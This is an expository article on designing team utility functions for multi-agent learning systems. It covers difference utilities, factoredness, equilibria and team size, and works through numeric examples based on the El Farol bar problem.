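# Team utility functions in multi-agent systems that maximise a global utility

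## The design problem: many agents, one global utility

A team utility function is a single reward function that the designer of a multi-agent system gives to every member of a group of learning agents. An agent here is any component that chooses actions and adjusts its choices based on the results, such as a router that forwards packets through a network, a rover on another planet, or a language model that works on a task alongside other language models. The designer measures the performance of the whole system with a global utility, written G. Each agent maximises its private utility, the function that determines its reward, which may differ from G. The designer has to choose a private utility for every agent, and a team utility is one of the options.

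### An inverse problem

Economists and game theorists usually start from what each participant wants and work out how the group will behave. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, called this the forward problem and asked the inverse question: given a global utility G, which private utilities should the agents have so that G is high when each agent pursues its own?

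Wolpert and Tumer worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, and some of their examples come from space missions, such as constellations of satellites and planetary rovers whose G is the quality of the scientific data they collect. Others are packet routing, power grids and air traffic. In such systems a central controller may lack the links to reach every component or the computing power to decide for all of them, and sometimes nobody knows what algorithm it should run. Engineers usually modelled the whole system and tuned the interactions by hand, which Wolpert and Tumer thought laborious and fragile. They proposed letting every component learn instead. They called such a system a "collective intelligence", a term shortened to "collectives" in later papers.

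Learning here means reinforcement learning. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and shifts towards the actions that have brought the highest rewards, while still trying others now and then. It needs no model of the system around it, but it will learn whatever behaviour brings reward, even if the designer didn't intend it.

Governments face a related problem when they pass antitrust laws, because they have to adjust the incentives of people who already have goals. Wolpert and Tumer point out that the designer of artificial agents is much freer, because the agents have no earlier goals to work around. The designer doesn't need auctions and similar mechanisms, which economists use to get honest reports from people who have reason to hide information.

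A private utility should be aligned with the global utility G, so that an action which raises the agent's utility does not lower G. It should also be learnable, so that the agent can tell from its reward what difference its action made.

Agogino and Tumer (2006), in *Handling communication restrictions and team formation in congestion games*, illustrate both demands with a company. The board wants the best possible bottom line, which corresponds to G, and must decide how to pay the employees. Stock options provide alignment, since what is good for the company is then good for the employee. How learnable they are depends on the size of the company. In a company of ten, an employee's good work has some chance of showing in the share price. In a company of fifty thousand, the price moves for reasons that have almost nothing to do with any one employee, so employees learn almost nothing from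 it about how to work better. Agogino and Tumer remark that options do work better in small companies in practice, but they give no data for this.

### The bar problem

Much of the experimental work on collectives uses the El Farol bar problem, a toy problem devised by the economist Brian Arthur. Each person decides whether to go to a bar by guessing how crowded it will be. If most people expect a quiet evening, most people go, and the bar is crowded. The researchers at Ames generalised the problem so that every week each agent picks one of several bars (or, in some papers, one of seven nights at a single bar), and G is the sum of how good the evening was at each bar.

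The joint action z records what every agent did in a given week. Agent i controls the part z_i, and the other agents control the rest, z_-i. Each agent's choice is a row of zeros with a single 1 under the bar it picked. The other agents' places in z_i are filled with zeros, as is agent i's place in z_-i, so z = z_i + z_-i.

If x_k is the number of agents at bar k, then

G(z) = Σ_k x_k exp(−x_k / c)

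where the sum runs over all the bars and c is a constant that sets the ideal crowd. A nearly empty bar is dull and a packed one is unpleasant, and the value of a bar peaks when exactly c agents attend. Agogino and Tumer ran their tests with 100 agents and c = 5. A bar is then worth 1.84 with 5 visitors, 1.35 with 10, and only 0.37 with 20. Twenty agents at one bar produce about a fifth of what five would.

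G does not take fairness into account. If there are far more agents than good places, G is highest when c agents sit in every bar but one and the rest crowd into the last bar, which is then worth almost nothing. Any scheme that gets the agents to maximise G must therefore get most of them to accept a place in the overcrowded bar.

### Four choices of private utility

The obvious private utility is the local reward, which an agent earns directly from the environment by its own actions. In the bar problem, the natural version divides a bar's value equally among its visitors, so each receives exp(−x/c). These shares add up exactly to G, but agents that maximise their own shares can still lower G. If a bar has five visitors, each receives 0.37. A sixth agent who joins them receives 0.30, which may well be more than it could get elsewhere. But the original five now also receive 0.30, a loss of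 about 0.07 each and 0.33 in all, and the bar's total value falls slightly. The local reward leaves out this effect on other agents' rewards, which is called an externality. When every agent behaves like the sixth visitor, the result is a tragedy of the commons, in which each pursues its own reward and all end up worse off.

The designer can fix this by giving every agent G itself as its utility, an arrangement known as a team game. Private and global utility are then the same function, so they are perfectly aligned. But each agent has trouble seeing how its own actions affect G, just as an employee with stock options in a large firm has trouble seeing how their work affects the share price. In Agogino and Tumer's bar problem, each of the hundred agents picks a bar at random 5 per cent of the time, so about five are experimenting in a typical week. An agent whose reward has just gone up cannot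 tell whether its own choice or another agent's was responsible.

A difference utility keeps the alignment and removes much of the noise. It is agent-specific: the designer computes it separately for each agent, as G minus the value G would have if that agent had taken some fixed action instead,

D_i(z) = G(z) − G(z_-i + f_i)

where f_i is the fixed action. The usual choice for f_i is "absent", a row of zeros, and the formula then reduces to G(z) − G(z_-i). Whatever agent i does, the subtracted term stays the same, since it contains only the actions of the others and a constant. So if agent i changes its action while the others stand still, D_i moves by exactly as much as G does.

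In the bar problem, removing one agent changes the attendance at only one bar, so the values of all the other bars cancel. The agent's difference utility is therefore the value of its own bar with x visitors minus the value with x − 1. At a bar with three visitors, each visitor's difference utility is 1.65 − 1.34 = +0.31. At a bar with six, it is 1.81 − 1.84 = −0.03 for each visitor, regardless of the order of arrival, because the bar's value would be slightly higher without any one of them.

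| Visitors at the bar | Value of the bar | Local reward of each visitor | Difference utility of each visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.65 | 0.55 | +0.31 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 0.37 | +0.04 |
| 6 | 1.81 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.02 | −0.06 |

The local reward is positive however crowded the bar gets, but the difference utility turns negative at the sixth visitor, when G starts to fall. The gap between the two columns is the externality, which is the reward the other visitors lose. The sixth visitor receives a share of 0.30 but reduces the total reward of the other five by 0.33, so its difference utility is −0.03.

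Wolpert and Tumer also note in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can compute this reward from the attendance at its own bar, whereas G requires somebody to collect the attendance everywhere. This advantage depends on choosing "absent" as the fixed action. In Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, agents did better when the fixed action was a fictional average, a seventh of a visit to each of the seven nights. They quickly reached the optimum, while agents with the "absent" version reached only quite good performance. Alignment is equally exact in both versions, so the gain came from learnability, but every agent again needed the attendance for all seven nights.

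The early papers call the difference utility the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would have been without him. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) equates it with the marginal-contribution payoff of algorithmic game theory, which gives each player exactly what it adds to social welfare. The paper describes it as widely used for credit assignment, the task of working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result.

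### How much the choice matters

The clearest early test is in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999). It put 168 agents into a bar problem with seven nights and c = 6, four times as many agents as the seven nights could comfortably hold. Each agent kept a running estimate of each night's reward and picked nights at random, favouring those with higher estimates more strongly over time. Every run used the same learning algorithm and settings, and only the reward given to the agents differed.

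In a typical run, after 2,000 weeks, agents with the equal-share local reward had spread evenly over the week, about 24 to a night, and achieved an average global reward of 3.25. Agents that all received G reached 6.01. Agents with the difference reward reached 13.05, with six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh.

With the difference utility, 132 agents would stay on an overcrowded night because each would do worse by moving. An agent there has a difference utility of almost exactly zero, since one visitor more or less makes almost no difference to such a crowd. If it moved to a night with six other visitors, its difference utility would fall to −0.03. With the local reward, the same move would raise its reward from almost zero to 0.31, so it would move, and so would the other 131.

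The agents that received G eventually reached the optimum, but they needed about 6,500 weeks, more than thirty times as long as those with the difference reward. When only one night of the week counted towards G, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long. With the local reward, results in these runs got worse as the agents learned. The test may overstate the advantage of the difference reward, because the inventors of the difference utility ran it and the bar problem suits their method unusually well. The agents affect one another only through crowding, and a single subtraction gives the exact reward.

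Later research has met the same trade-off in other settings. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (Le and Ta, 2026) compared a summed reward for all agents with separate local rewards in two scenarios of a foraging game, using a current deep-learning algorithm. Training with the summed reward converged in both scenarios, but summing adds variance that grows with the number of agents. Training with local rewards can be faster, especially with many agents, but risks settling on poor behaviour where the task needs cooperation. Le and Ta call this the "reward dilemma". *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) addresses the same two demands in training teams of language models, where one model plans and others carry out the work. It describes the task as reconciling global task success with accurate feedback to each agent.

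Control theorists call the inverse problem "utility design", and they have a reason unrelated to noise for not giving every agent G. Even when utilities are perfectly aligned with G, so that no agent can raise its own utility at G's expense, the agents can get stuck at a joint action that no single agent can improve but a coordinated change by several would. The price of anarchy measures how far the worst such equilibrium falls short of the best joint action. *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* (2018) shows that suitably chosen local utilities that differ from the system objective can give significantly better guarantees on this measure than the objective itself. The best choice also depends on what the agents can observe. According to *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks* (2025), the marginal contribution is optimal in a network with "blind" agents,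 which cannot see what the others do.

Such guarantees may mean less for agents that learn. Piliouras and colleagues prove that in congestion games, which include the bar problem, the worst equilibria that set the bound are unstable, so agents following natural learning dynamics would almost never end up there. A designer who chooses utilities to improve the worst case may therefore be guarding against an outcome that does not occur.

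The designer's remaining choice is a team utility, which lies between an agent-specific utility and G for everyone. The designer divides the agents into teams and gives every member of a team the same private utility. In the company, this would be a bonus based on a department's results. The idea dates from the start of the framework. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, divide all the agents into "subworlds" whose members share a utility, on the grounds that agents that strongly affect each other cannot then easily work at cross-purposes. In their bar experiments, however, each agent was its own subworld.

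## What a team utility is

Once the designer has divided the agents into teams, each team T needs a function U_T, whose value all its members receive as their reward. Designers commonly build U_T from either the members' individual rewards or the global utility G.

### Two constructions

The first construction pools the members' local rewards. If r_i(z) is the local reward of agent i when the joint action is z, the team utility is the mean over the team,

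U_T(z) = (1/|T|) Σ_{i in T} r_i(z)

where |T| is the number of members. A designer can also leave out the division and use the sum. For a given team, the mean and the sum rank joint actions in the same order, but the sum grows with the team, and some learning algorithms are sensitive to the size of the rewards. In the bar experiments that Wolpert and colleagues describe in *General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, an agent's preference for the better nights depended on how far apart its reward estimates were. With rewards ten times as large, the same agents would have explored much less.

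Pooling makes an agent take account of its effect on its teammates. In the earlier bar example, the sixth visitor reduces the other five visitors' rewards by 0.33 in total. If two of those five are its teammates, the team's summed reward includes 0.13 of this loss. The team utility leaves out the remaining 0.20, which falls on agents outside the team.

The second construction is the team difference utility, which extends the agent-specific difference utility to a group:

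D_T(z) = G(z) − G(z_-T + f_T)

Here z_-T denotes the actions of everyone outside the team, and f_T denotes a fixed action for each member. If the fixed action is "absent", D_T is the contribution of the team as a whole.

That contribution is generally not the sum of what the members contribute one by one. Let V(x) = x exp(−x/c) be the value of a bar with x visitors, and suppose that n_k of the x_k visitors at bar k belong to the team. Then

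D_T(z) = Σ_k [V(x_k) − V(x_k − n_k)]

and the bars that no member visits cancel out. Now suppose that the six visitors at one bar form a team. Each has an individual difference utility of −0.03, which adds up to about −0.2. But without all six the bar would be empty, so the team difference utility is +1.81.

To compute D_T, the designer needs only G and a record of what the agents did. She deletes the team's actions from the record and applies G again, without working out how the other agents would have behaved without the team. Wolpert and colleagues consider this a crucial strength because the designer doesn't need to know anything about the system's dynamics. But the edited record may describe a situation that could never happen. If some agents always follow a leader to the same bar, deleting the leader's actions leaves a record in which the followers are still at that bar, with nobody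 to follow. Wolpert and colleagues therefore liken D_T to the effect of the team never having existed only when separate teams do not directly affect one another.

### Team size as a dial

If a team has one member, D_T is that agent's individual difference utility. If the team contains everyone, z_-T is empty and the subtracted term contains only fixed actions, so D_T is G minus a constant. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which action is best, so this is the team game. The designer can move between these two cases in steps by changing the team size.

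In a small example, 19 agents are spread over three bars, with 6 at the first, 3 at the second and 10 at the third, and c = 5. One agent then moves from the first bar to the second, which raises G from 4.81 to 4.99. The table gives this agent's utility before and after the move for three possible teams. The team of four starts with two members at the first bar (including the agent that moves) and one at each of the others.

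| The agent's team | Sum of local rewards | Team difference utility |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 0.30 → 0.45 | −0.03 → 0.15 |
| Four agents | 1.29 → 1.40 | 0.18 → 0.36 |
| All 19 agents | 4.81 → 4.99 | 4.81 → 4.99 |

The team difference utility rises by 0.18 in every row, exactly as much as G. The summed local rewards also rise, but by a different amount for each team, and they match the change in G only when the team contains everyone. In that last row both utilities equal G. The summed rewards do so because local rewards in the bar problem add up to G, and the team difference utility does so because three empty bars are worth nothing. For a team of one, the summed rewards reduce to the agent's local reward, while the team difference utility reduces to its individual difference utility.

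The team difference utility responds identically to the agent's own move at every team size, but in this example a larger team exposes each member's reward to more of what other agents do. Suppose that the agent stays where it is and another agent, outside the team of four, moves from the third bar to the second. The lone agent's difference utility remains at −0.03 because nothing has changed at its own bar. The utility of the team of four falls from 0.18 to 0.03 because two of its members are at the bars where attendance changed. With everyone in one team, the utility rises from 4.81 to 5.09.

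### Subworlds

The team form of the difference utility appeared in print no later than the individual form. Wolpert, Tumer and Frank, in *Using Collective Intelligence to Route Internet Traffic*, define the utility only for subworlds, the sets of agents that share a utility. Each agent in their simulated networks is a router paired with a destination, and it decides where that router sends traffic bound for that destination. All agents with the same destination form one subworld, so a router can host agents from several subworlds, although each agent belongs to only one.

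G is the negative of the total delay of all traffic, so maximising G keeps the delay low. For each router, the difference is the delay with all traffic minus the delay without the traffic for the team's destination. Every packet carries a running total of these differences in its header. The destination adds up the totals it receives and returns the sum to all the routers that sent traffic there. The members of a team therefore receive the same number, and no central controller has to compute it.

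Wolpert and colleagues compared this scheme with shortest-path routing, in which each router sends its packets by the path it expects to be fastest, regardless of the delay this causes other traffic. When every router knew the recent load on all the others, shortest-path routing was 12.5 per cent worse than the theoretical optimum, while routers with the team difference utility reached the optimum. A version that had to learn from local observations closed about 36 per cent of the gap, but its routers were helped by choosing at random between the path they had learned to prefer and the path the fully informed shortest-path algorithm would have taken. The comparison did not include individual difference utilities or a team game. It is evidence that a team difference utility can beat selfish routing, but not that teams of this size work better than smaller or larger ones.

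*General Principles* uses the same definition and adds that the subworlds must together include every agent. In these two papers, the team form is the general definition. The early papers cite one another, some as still forthcoming, so their dates don't show which form was devised first.

In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, Wolpert and Tumer start from the single agent instead. An agent's "effect set" is everything in the system, now or later, that would change if the agent changed its state at the start. The agent's utility is G minus the value of G with the whole effect set fixed. If several agents have substantially the same effect set, the formula gives them essentially the same utility, and Wolpert and Tumer call such a group a subworld. They compare its members to the players of a team game whose "world" is the subworld. These agents share a utility because they affect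 the same things, whereas in the other two papers agents share one because the designer put them in one subworld.

The survey's version also lets a designer choose separately whose actions to delete from the record and who receives the resulting utility. The formula for D_T merges these choices, since the team's actions are deleted and the team receives the result. But an effect set can contain the later actions of other agents, so a leader could receive a utility that deletes its followers' actions as well as its own, even if the followers receive a different utility. The leader's utility would then be agent-specific, although its formula deletes the actions of a whole group.

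By 2006 the order of presentation had reversed. In their work on congestion games, Agogino and Tumer first give the formula for a single agent, then introduce teams to help agents that cannot observe enough of the system.

### What the members of a team share

The word "team" can refer to three separate arrangements. The members may share a utility function, which determines all their rewards. They may share information, so that each knows what any of them has observed. Or they may choose jointly, so that a single decision procedure selects the actions of the whole team.

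For example, two robots have to lift a beam together. The global utility G is 1 if both lift, 0 if both wait, and −1 if one lifts alone and the beam slides off. Giving both robots G as their utility does not guarantee that they will lift, because if both are waiting, either would make things worse by lifting alone. Sharing information doesn't solve this, because a robot that knows the other is waiting has even more reason to wait. With joint choice, a single procedure compares the four combinations of actions and selects the one in which both lift.

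In Agogino and Tumer's definition of a team, each agent belongs to exactly one team, receives that team's utility, and shares its knowledge of the system with its teammates. In their bar problem, sharing knowledge means that a member can find out what any agent did if at least one teammate can talk to that agent. The definition does not require teammates to choose together, and each agent keeps its own estimates of what the different bars are worth and picks a bar for itself.

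Agogino and Tumer combine the second and third conditions because members who share a utility benefit from whatever helps a teammate, and can therefore naturally be assumed to share what they know. In their earlier short paper, *Team Formation and Communication Restrictions in Collectives* (2003), agents join teams mainly to learn more about their environment.

This definition is stricter than that of a subworld, which requires only membership and a shared utility. The difference matters for experiments on team size because when Agogino and Tumer enlarge a team, they both change its members' utility and give them more information. Any improvement in performance could come from either change, so a designer whose agents already observe everything cannot expect the same benefit from larger teams.

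Joint choice is the most demanding of the three arrangements. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, point out that a group of agents with the same rewards and the same utility could in principle become a single agent that chooses everyone's actions. But the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents that each choose one of seven nights have about 282 million joint actions, whereas ten separate learners need only 70 reward estimates in total. Methods that plan for the whole group usually break the problem into smaller parts, which they can do only if each agent directly affects just a few others. Agents that learn separately with a shared utility avoid the large search, but they have to find good combinations by trial and error.

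### Economic teams and coalitions

Economists had a theory of teams well before the work on collectives. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), treat a team as a group of people who have the same payoff but different information. Two sales managers of one firm, for example, may each know the demand in their own region and have to set prices without knowing the demand in the other. In general, member i observes y_i, which is some part of the state of the world x, and follows a rule α_i that turns the observation into an action. The problem is to find the rules that maximise the expected common payoff,

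E[u(x, α_1(y_1), …, α_n(y_n))]

and to decide whether it would be worth paying for the members to know more.

If u is G, the members of such a team have the private utilities of a team game. But Marschak and Radner take the common payoff as given and look for the best rules and arrangement of information, whereas in a collective the designer has to choose the payoff and the agents learn their own rules. Agogino and Tumer's teams pool everything their members know, which removes the differences in information that create the problem Marschak and Radner study.

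A team with a shared utility differs from a coalition in cooperative game theory, which is a group of players who each have their own interests and work together because they can obtain more that way. Coalition members have to divide the proceeds, and a player who could do better elsewhere may leave. Much of the theory concerns which divisions are fair and which would keep the coalition together. Team members have nothing to divide. If the team utility is 10, every member receives a reward of 10, because the reward is only a number in a learning algorithm and the designer can copy it to each member. Team members also do not choose their team unless the designer gives them that option.

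Cooperative game theory also typically measures a group's worth differently, starting from what a coalition could obtain on its own, while the team difference utility measures what the whole system would lose without the team. In the bar problem, two agents on their own could produce an evening worth 1.34. If they are among six visitors at a bar, their team difference utility is only 0.01, because the other four would produce an evening worth almost as much without them.

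Agogino and Tumer list research on coalitions as related work, and some of its problems also arise in teams. They cite Ketchpel, who used a local auction to set the value of each agent's contribution to a coalition, and Sandholm and Lesser, who studied coalitions whose computing costs rise with their size. A team's designer may also have to consider such costs, but can include them in G without needing the members to agree on who pays.

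### When a team reward is not a team utility

In research on problems with several objectives, a reward is a list of numbers, one for each objective, and a utility is a function that turns the list into a single number according to somebody's preferences. Rădulescu and colleagues classify problems by both. The agents may all receive the same list (a "team reward") or different ones. Separately, they may serve a single set of preferences (a "team utility"), serve their own preferences, or face a designer who wants to maximise some measure of social welfare.

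One of the resulting combinations is a team reward with individual utilities. Rădulescu and colleagues give the example of an online game in which a group of players goes on quests together. A quest brings every player the same expected amounts of experience, currency and gear, but the players value these differently. Suppose one quest yields 10 points of experience and 2 coins, and another yields 4 points and 8 coins. A player who gives experience a weight of 0.8 and coins a weight of 0.2 values the quests at 8.4 and 4.8, and so prefers the first. A player with the weights reversed values them at 3.6 and 7.2 and prefers the second, even though both players receive the same rewards from each quest.

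Players in this position will all reject a plan that is worse than another in every objective, though they might not if each received a different reward. To choose among the remaining plans, they have to negotiate or find a plan that none of them wants to abandon. In the terminology of collectives, these players do not have a team utility, because they maximise different functions.

Such a gap can also appear with a single objective. A reward usually reflects one moment, while a utility can depend on the whole history, and a learning agent often discounts later rewards. Rădulescu and colleagues note that their model allows each agent to have its own discount factor. Two agents could then receive the same reward at every step and still disagree about whether to give up a small gain now for a larger one later. A designer who wants a true team utility must therefore check both what rewards the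 agents receive and how they add them up over time.

The classification does not include the opposite combination, individual rewards with a team utility, as a realistic case. Even if all the agents had the same preferences, they would apply them to different rewards and get different utilities. The first construction, the mean of the members' local rewards, avoids this problem by pooling the rewards before the agents learn from them. Rădulescu and colleagues describe a special case that makes this step explicit, in which every agent receives a list containing each agent's reward. An agent that considers only its own entry maximises its local reward. If all the members of a team use the mean of the team's entries, they have a team utility.

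## When a team utility agrees with the global utility

In the example with 19 agents and three bars, one agent's move raised the team difference utility by exactly as much as it raised G, but raised the summed local rewards by a different amount. The team difference utility changes by the same amount as G for every move an agent could make, whatever the team. Whether the summed local rewards also do so depends on how the move affects agents outside the team.

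### Factoredness

A private utility g_i is fully factored if agent i's own changes of action always move it in the same direction as G. Formally,

g_i(z) ≥ g_i(z') ⇔ G(z) ≥ G(z') for all z and z' with z_-i = z'_-i

so the two joint actions may differ only in what agent i does. Agogino and Tumer print the last condition as z_i = z'_i, which would hold the agent's own action fixed and let everyone else's vary. This is a misprint, since their next sentence speaks of states that differ only for agent i.

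The condition applies in both directions, so a move that leaves G unchanged must also leave g_i unchanged. The sizes of the changes do not matter, so 2G and G³ are both fully factored.

Many utilities agree with G for some moves and not for others. Agogino and Tumer measure the degree of factoredness as a share of pairs,

F_i = Σ u[(g_i(z) − g_i(z'))(G(z) − G(z'))] / Σ 1

where both sums run over all pairs z and z' with z_-i = z'_-i, and u[x] is 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The product is positive when g_i and G both rise or both fall.

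Suppose five agents are at one bar, nine at a second and nineteen at a third, and one more agent has to choose a bar. As before, c = 5.

| The agent's choice | Visitors including the agent | Its local reward | Its effect on G |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bar | 6 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| Second bar | 10 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| Third bar | 20 | 0.02 | −0.06 |

The local reward and G both rank the first bar above the other two. They order the second and third differently, because one more visitor does less harm at a bar that is already badly overcrowded. The local reward therefore matches G in two of the three comparisons. To get F_i, the designer would repeat this for every possible arrangement of the other agents.

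In the formula, u counts ties as failures. The formula also pairs each joint action with itself, which always gives a tie, so even G scores only 6 out of 9 in this example, and the local reward scores 4 out of 9. F_i = 1 means "fully factored" only if the designer leaves out the pairs in which both functions tie.

F_i is also a crude guide to performance. It gives the same weight to arrangements the agents never reach as to those they reach often, and to a mistake that lowers the global utility by 0.07 as to one that lowers it by 7. Agents using a utility with a high degree of factoredness can still perform badly if the few errors are large or occur in arrangements they reach often.

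Wolpert and Tumer define the full property through percentiles. For a given joint action, they define an agent's "intelligence" as the share of its possible moves that would have been no better than the one it made. An agent at the third bar has an intelligence of one third by its local reward and two thirds by its effect on G. A system is factored if every agent's intelligence by its private utility always equals its intelligence by G. With a finite number of moves, this is equivalent to the condition above, since both definitions depend only on how the functions rank an agent's moves.

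### Difference utilities for individuals and teams

As explained earlier, an agent's individual difference utility changes by exactly as much as G when that agent alone changes its action, because the agent cannot affect the subtracted term. The same argument works for a team T whose members all receive D_T. Suppose that a member's move takes the joint action from z to z', while everyone else stays put. The move doesn't alter the actions of agents outside the team, and f_T is fixed, so the subtracted term cancels:

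D_T(z') − D_T(z) = [G(z') − G(z_-T + f_T)] − [G(z) − G(z_-T + f_T)] = G(z') − G(z)

Equal changes have the same sign, so both utilities are fully factored. The argument holds for a team of any size and membership, and for any choice of fixed actions. A designer could give some agents individual difference utilities and put others in teams, and every agent's utility would still be fully factored.

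Wolpert and Tumer state that G minus any function that does not depend on the agent's own action is factored. A utility therefore stays factored if the subtracted term removes other agents along with agent i. Agogino and Tumer describe such a utility for agents with poor communication, which removes agent i and everyone it cannot observe. They note that it is still fully factored, though it may be much noisier. The team difference utility removes agent i and its teammates, so it is factored for the same reason.

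The proof assumes that agents outside the team don't change their actions. If an outsider reacts to agent i's move before the designer computes G, the record of outside actions changes and the subtracted term no longer cancels. The designer can avoid this by fixing agent i's whole effect set, or by putting the agent that reacts into the same team, so that its reaction is replaced along with the rest of the team's actions.

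If several team members change their actions at once, the team difference utility D_T still changes by exactly as much as G, because z_-T stays the same. The individual utility D_i lacks this property, because the term it subtracts contains the teammates' actions and changes when they do.

The choice of team utility matters if a team chooses its actions jointly. Suppose six agents form a team, and each can go to an otherwise empty bar or stay at home. If the team maximised the sum of its members' individual difference utilities, it would send only two agents, where the sum peaks at 1.04, and the global utility would be 1.34. If it maximised the team difference utility, it would send five, and the global utility would be 1.84, the highest possible.

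### The same stable points

A pure Nash equilibrium is a joint action at which no agent can raise its own utility by changing only its own action. "Pure" means that every agent settles on one action and does not randomise. In the notation of Bakolas and Lee (2020), in *Decentralized Game-Theoretic Control for Dynamic Task Allocation Problems for Multi-Agent Systems*, a joint action a* is such an equilibrium if

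U_i(a*_i, a*_-i) ≥ U_i(a_i, a*_-i)

for every agent i and every action a_i it could take instead.

If all the utilities are fully factored, a move raises the moving agent's utility exactly when it raises G. The pure Nash equilibria are then the joint actions at which no single agent can raise G. This condition depends only on G, so every fully factored set of utilities has the same pure equilibria. Replacing individual difference utilities with team difference utilities, or with G itself, changes what the agents observe while they learn but leaves these equilibria unchanged.

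Bakolas and Lee prove a closely related result for agents that divide up tasks at different places, such as taking measurements or picking up packages. Each agent's utility is its marginal contribution to G, which is the difference utility with "no task" as the fixed action. They show that these utilities make an exact potential game with G as the potential, which means that whenever one agent alone changes its action, G changes by exactly as much as that agent's utility. The calculation for D_T above shows that team difference utilities also make an exact potential game with potential G.

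At least one pure equilibrium must therefore exist, because no agent can raise G when G is already at its maximum. Agents can also find an equilibrium without a central controller. If they take turns and each moves only when this raises its own utility, every move also raises G. With a finite number of joint actions, the process must eventually stop at an equilibrium. Agents that are still learning are away from equilibrium most of the time. Wolpert and Tumer point out that factored utilities give agents the right incentives there too, and say that game theory and mechanism design rarely consider incentives away from equilibrium.

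Learning agents usually judge an action by its average reward over many rounds, in which the other agents keep changing what they do. As a result, even a fully factored utility can teach an agent to prefer an action with a lower average G. Suppose one action always leads to G = 3, while a second leads to G = 0 or G = 5 with equal chance, depending on what another agent does. The first action has the higher average G, 3 against 2.5. But an agent rewarded with G³, which is fully factored, would learn to prefer the second, because its average reward is 62.5 against 27.

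Difference utilities avoid this problem because they match the size of every change in G. As long as the other agents do not respond to the agent's choice, the average difference in utility between two of its actions is the same under D_i, D_T and G. With enough samples, the agent would learn the same ranking of actions from any of them, although the noise around the averages can differ greatly.

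### A trap that a shared utility does not remove

Individual difference utilities have the same stable points as G, including the bad ones. The two robots that had to lift a beam could therefore still get stuck waiting, as they could when both received G. The same problem arises when two agents exchange messages and each can keep an old format or switch to a better one. G is 1 if neither switches, 2 if both switch, and 0 if only one does, because they can then no longer read each other's messages. The table gives each agent's individual difference utility and the pair's team difference utility, with "keep the old format" as the fixed action.

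| Who switches | G | D_1 | D_2 | D_T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only agent 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Only agent 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

When neither agent has switched, switching alone lowers both G and the agent's own utility by 1, whichever of these functions it receives. So both keep the old format. Both switching is also an equilibrium, and it is worth twice as much, but neither agent can reach it by switching alone.

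Random exploration helps only if there is a lot of it. If the other agent switches in a share p of the rounds, switching gives an average G of 2p and keeping the old format gives 1 − p, so switching is better only when p is above one third. If each agent tries the new format in 5 per cent of rounds, the other finds that switching gives an average of 0.10 and keeping gives 0.95, so both become less likely to switch as they learn.

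As with the beam, the agents avoid the trap if they choose jointly. *Strong Price of Anarchy for Machine Load Balancing*, by Fiat, Kaplan and colleagues, credits Robert Aumann with defining a strong equilibrium in 1959 as a Nash equilibrium that is also resilient to deviations by coalitions. The paper also considers a weaker version in which the coalition may have at most k members. Keeping the old format is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one, because both agents gain if they switch together.

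If every team chooses jointly and receives its team difference utility, a joint action is stable when no team can raise G by a coordinated change among its members. Merging two teams can remove stable joint actions but never add any, because the merged team can make every change that either team could make before. With all agents in one team, only the joint actions with the highest possible G are stable. These are stable however the agents are divided into teams, so a stable joint action always exists.

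There is no such general guarantee when groups pursue their members' own interests. In *On Singleton Congestion Games with Resilience Against Collusion*, Caskurlu, Ekici and Kizilkaya (2020) had to prove one for a particular class of games, in which each agent uses one of the resources accessible to it and wants the least crowded, and all the resources have the same cost function. In these games, some outcome withstands deviations by single agents, by groups fixed in advance and by the whole population. They believe that this is the strongest guarantee of its kind for congestion games.

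### Teams that add up their local rewards

Agreement with G is less certain for team utilities built from local rewards. Assume that G is the sum of all agents' local rewards, as in the bar problem, and let U_T be the sum over the team. When agent i changes its action, the change in G splits into the part that falls on the team and the part that falls on everyone else:

ΔG = Σ_{j in T} Δr_j + Σ_{j not in T} Δr_j = ΔU_T + E_T

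E_T is the externality on outsiders, the total effect of the move on the rewards of agents outside the team. ΔU_T has the wrong sign when E_T has the opposite sign and a larger magnitude. The same is true of the mean. If G also includes something that no agent's local reward reflects, such as fuel the designer pays for, the formula needs another term.

Each of twelve agents can take an action that lowers its own utility by 1 and then raises every agent's utility, including its own, by 0.3. Each time an agent takes this action, the global utility G rises by 12 × 0.3 − 1 = 2.6, and the utility of that agent's team, if it has k members, changes by 0.3k − 1.

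| Size of the team | Change in the team's total | Change in G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.7 | +2.6 |
| 3 | −0.1 | +2.6 |
| 4 | +0.2 | +2.6 |
| 12 | +2.6 | +2.6 |

In teams of three, the agents take much more of the benefit into account than they would alone, but in both cases nobody acts at equilibrium and G gains nothing. In teams of four, everyone acts and G gains 31.2. Agents act only if their team is larger than the cost divided by the benefit per agent, here 1/0.3 or about 3.3, so enlarging a team changes the equilibrium only when its size crosses this threshold. If the designer divided the twelve agents into two teams of five and one of two, the pair would not act and G would gain 26.

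Enlarging a team can make its utility disagree with G. Suppose that an action brings +1 to the agent who takes it, −2 to a teammate and +3 to an outsider, so G rises by 2. An agent maximising its own reward would take the action, but an agent maximising the team's total would not, because that total falls by 1. If the outsider joined the team, the total would rise by 2 and agree with G again.

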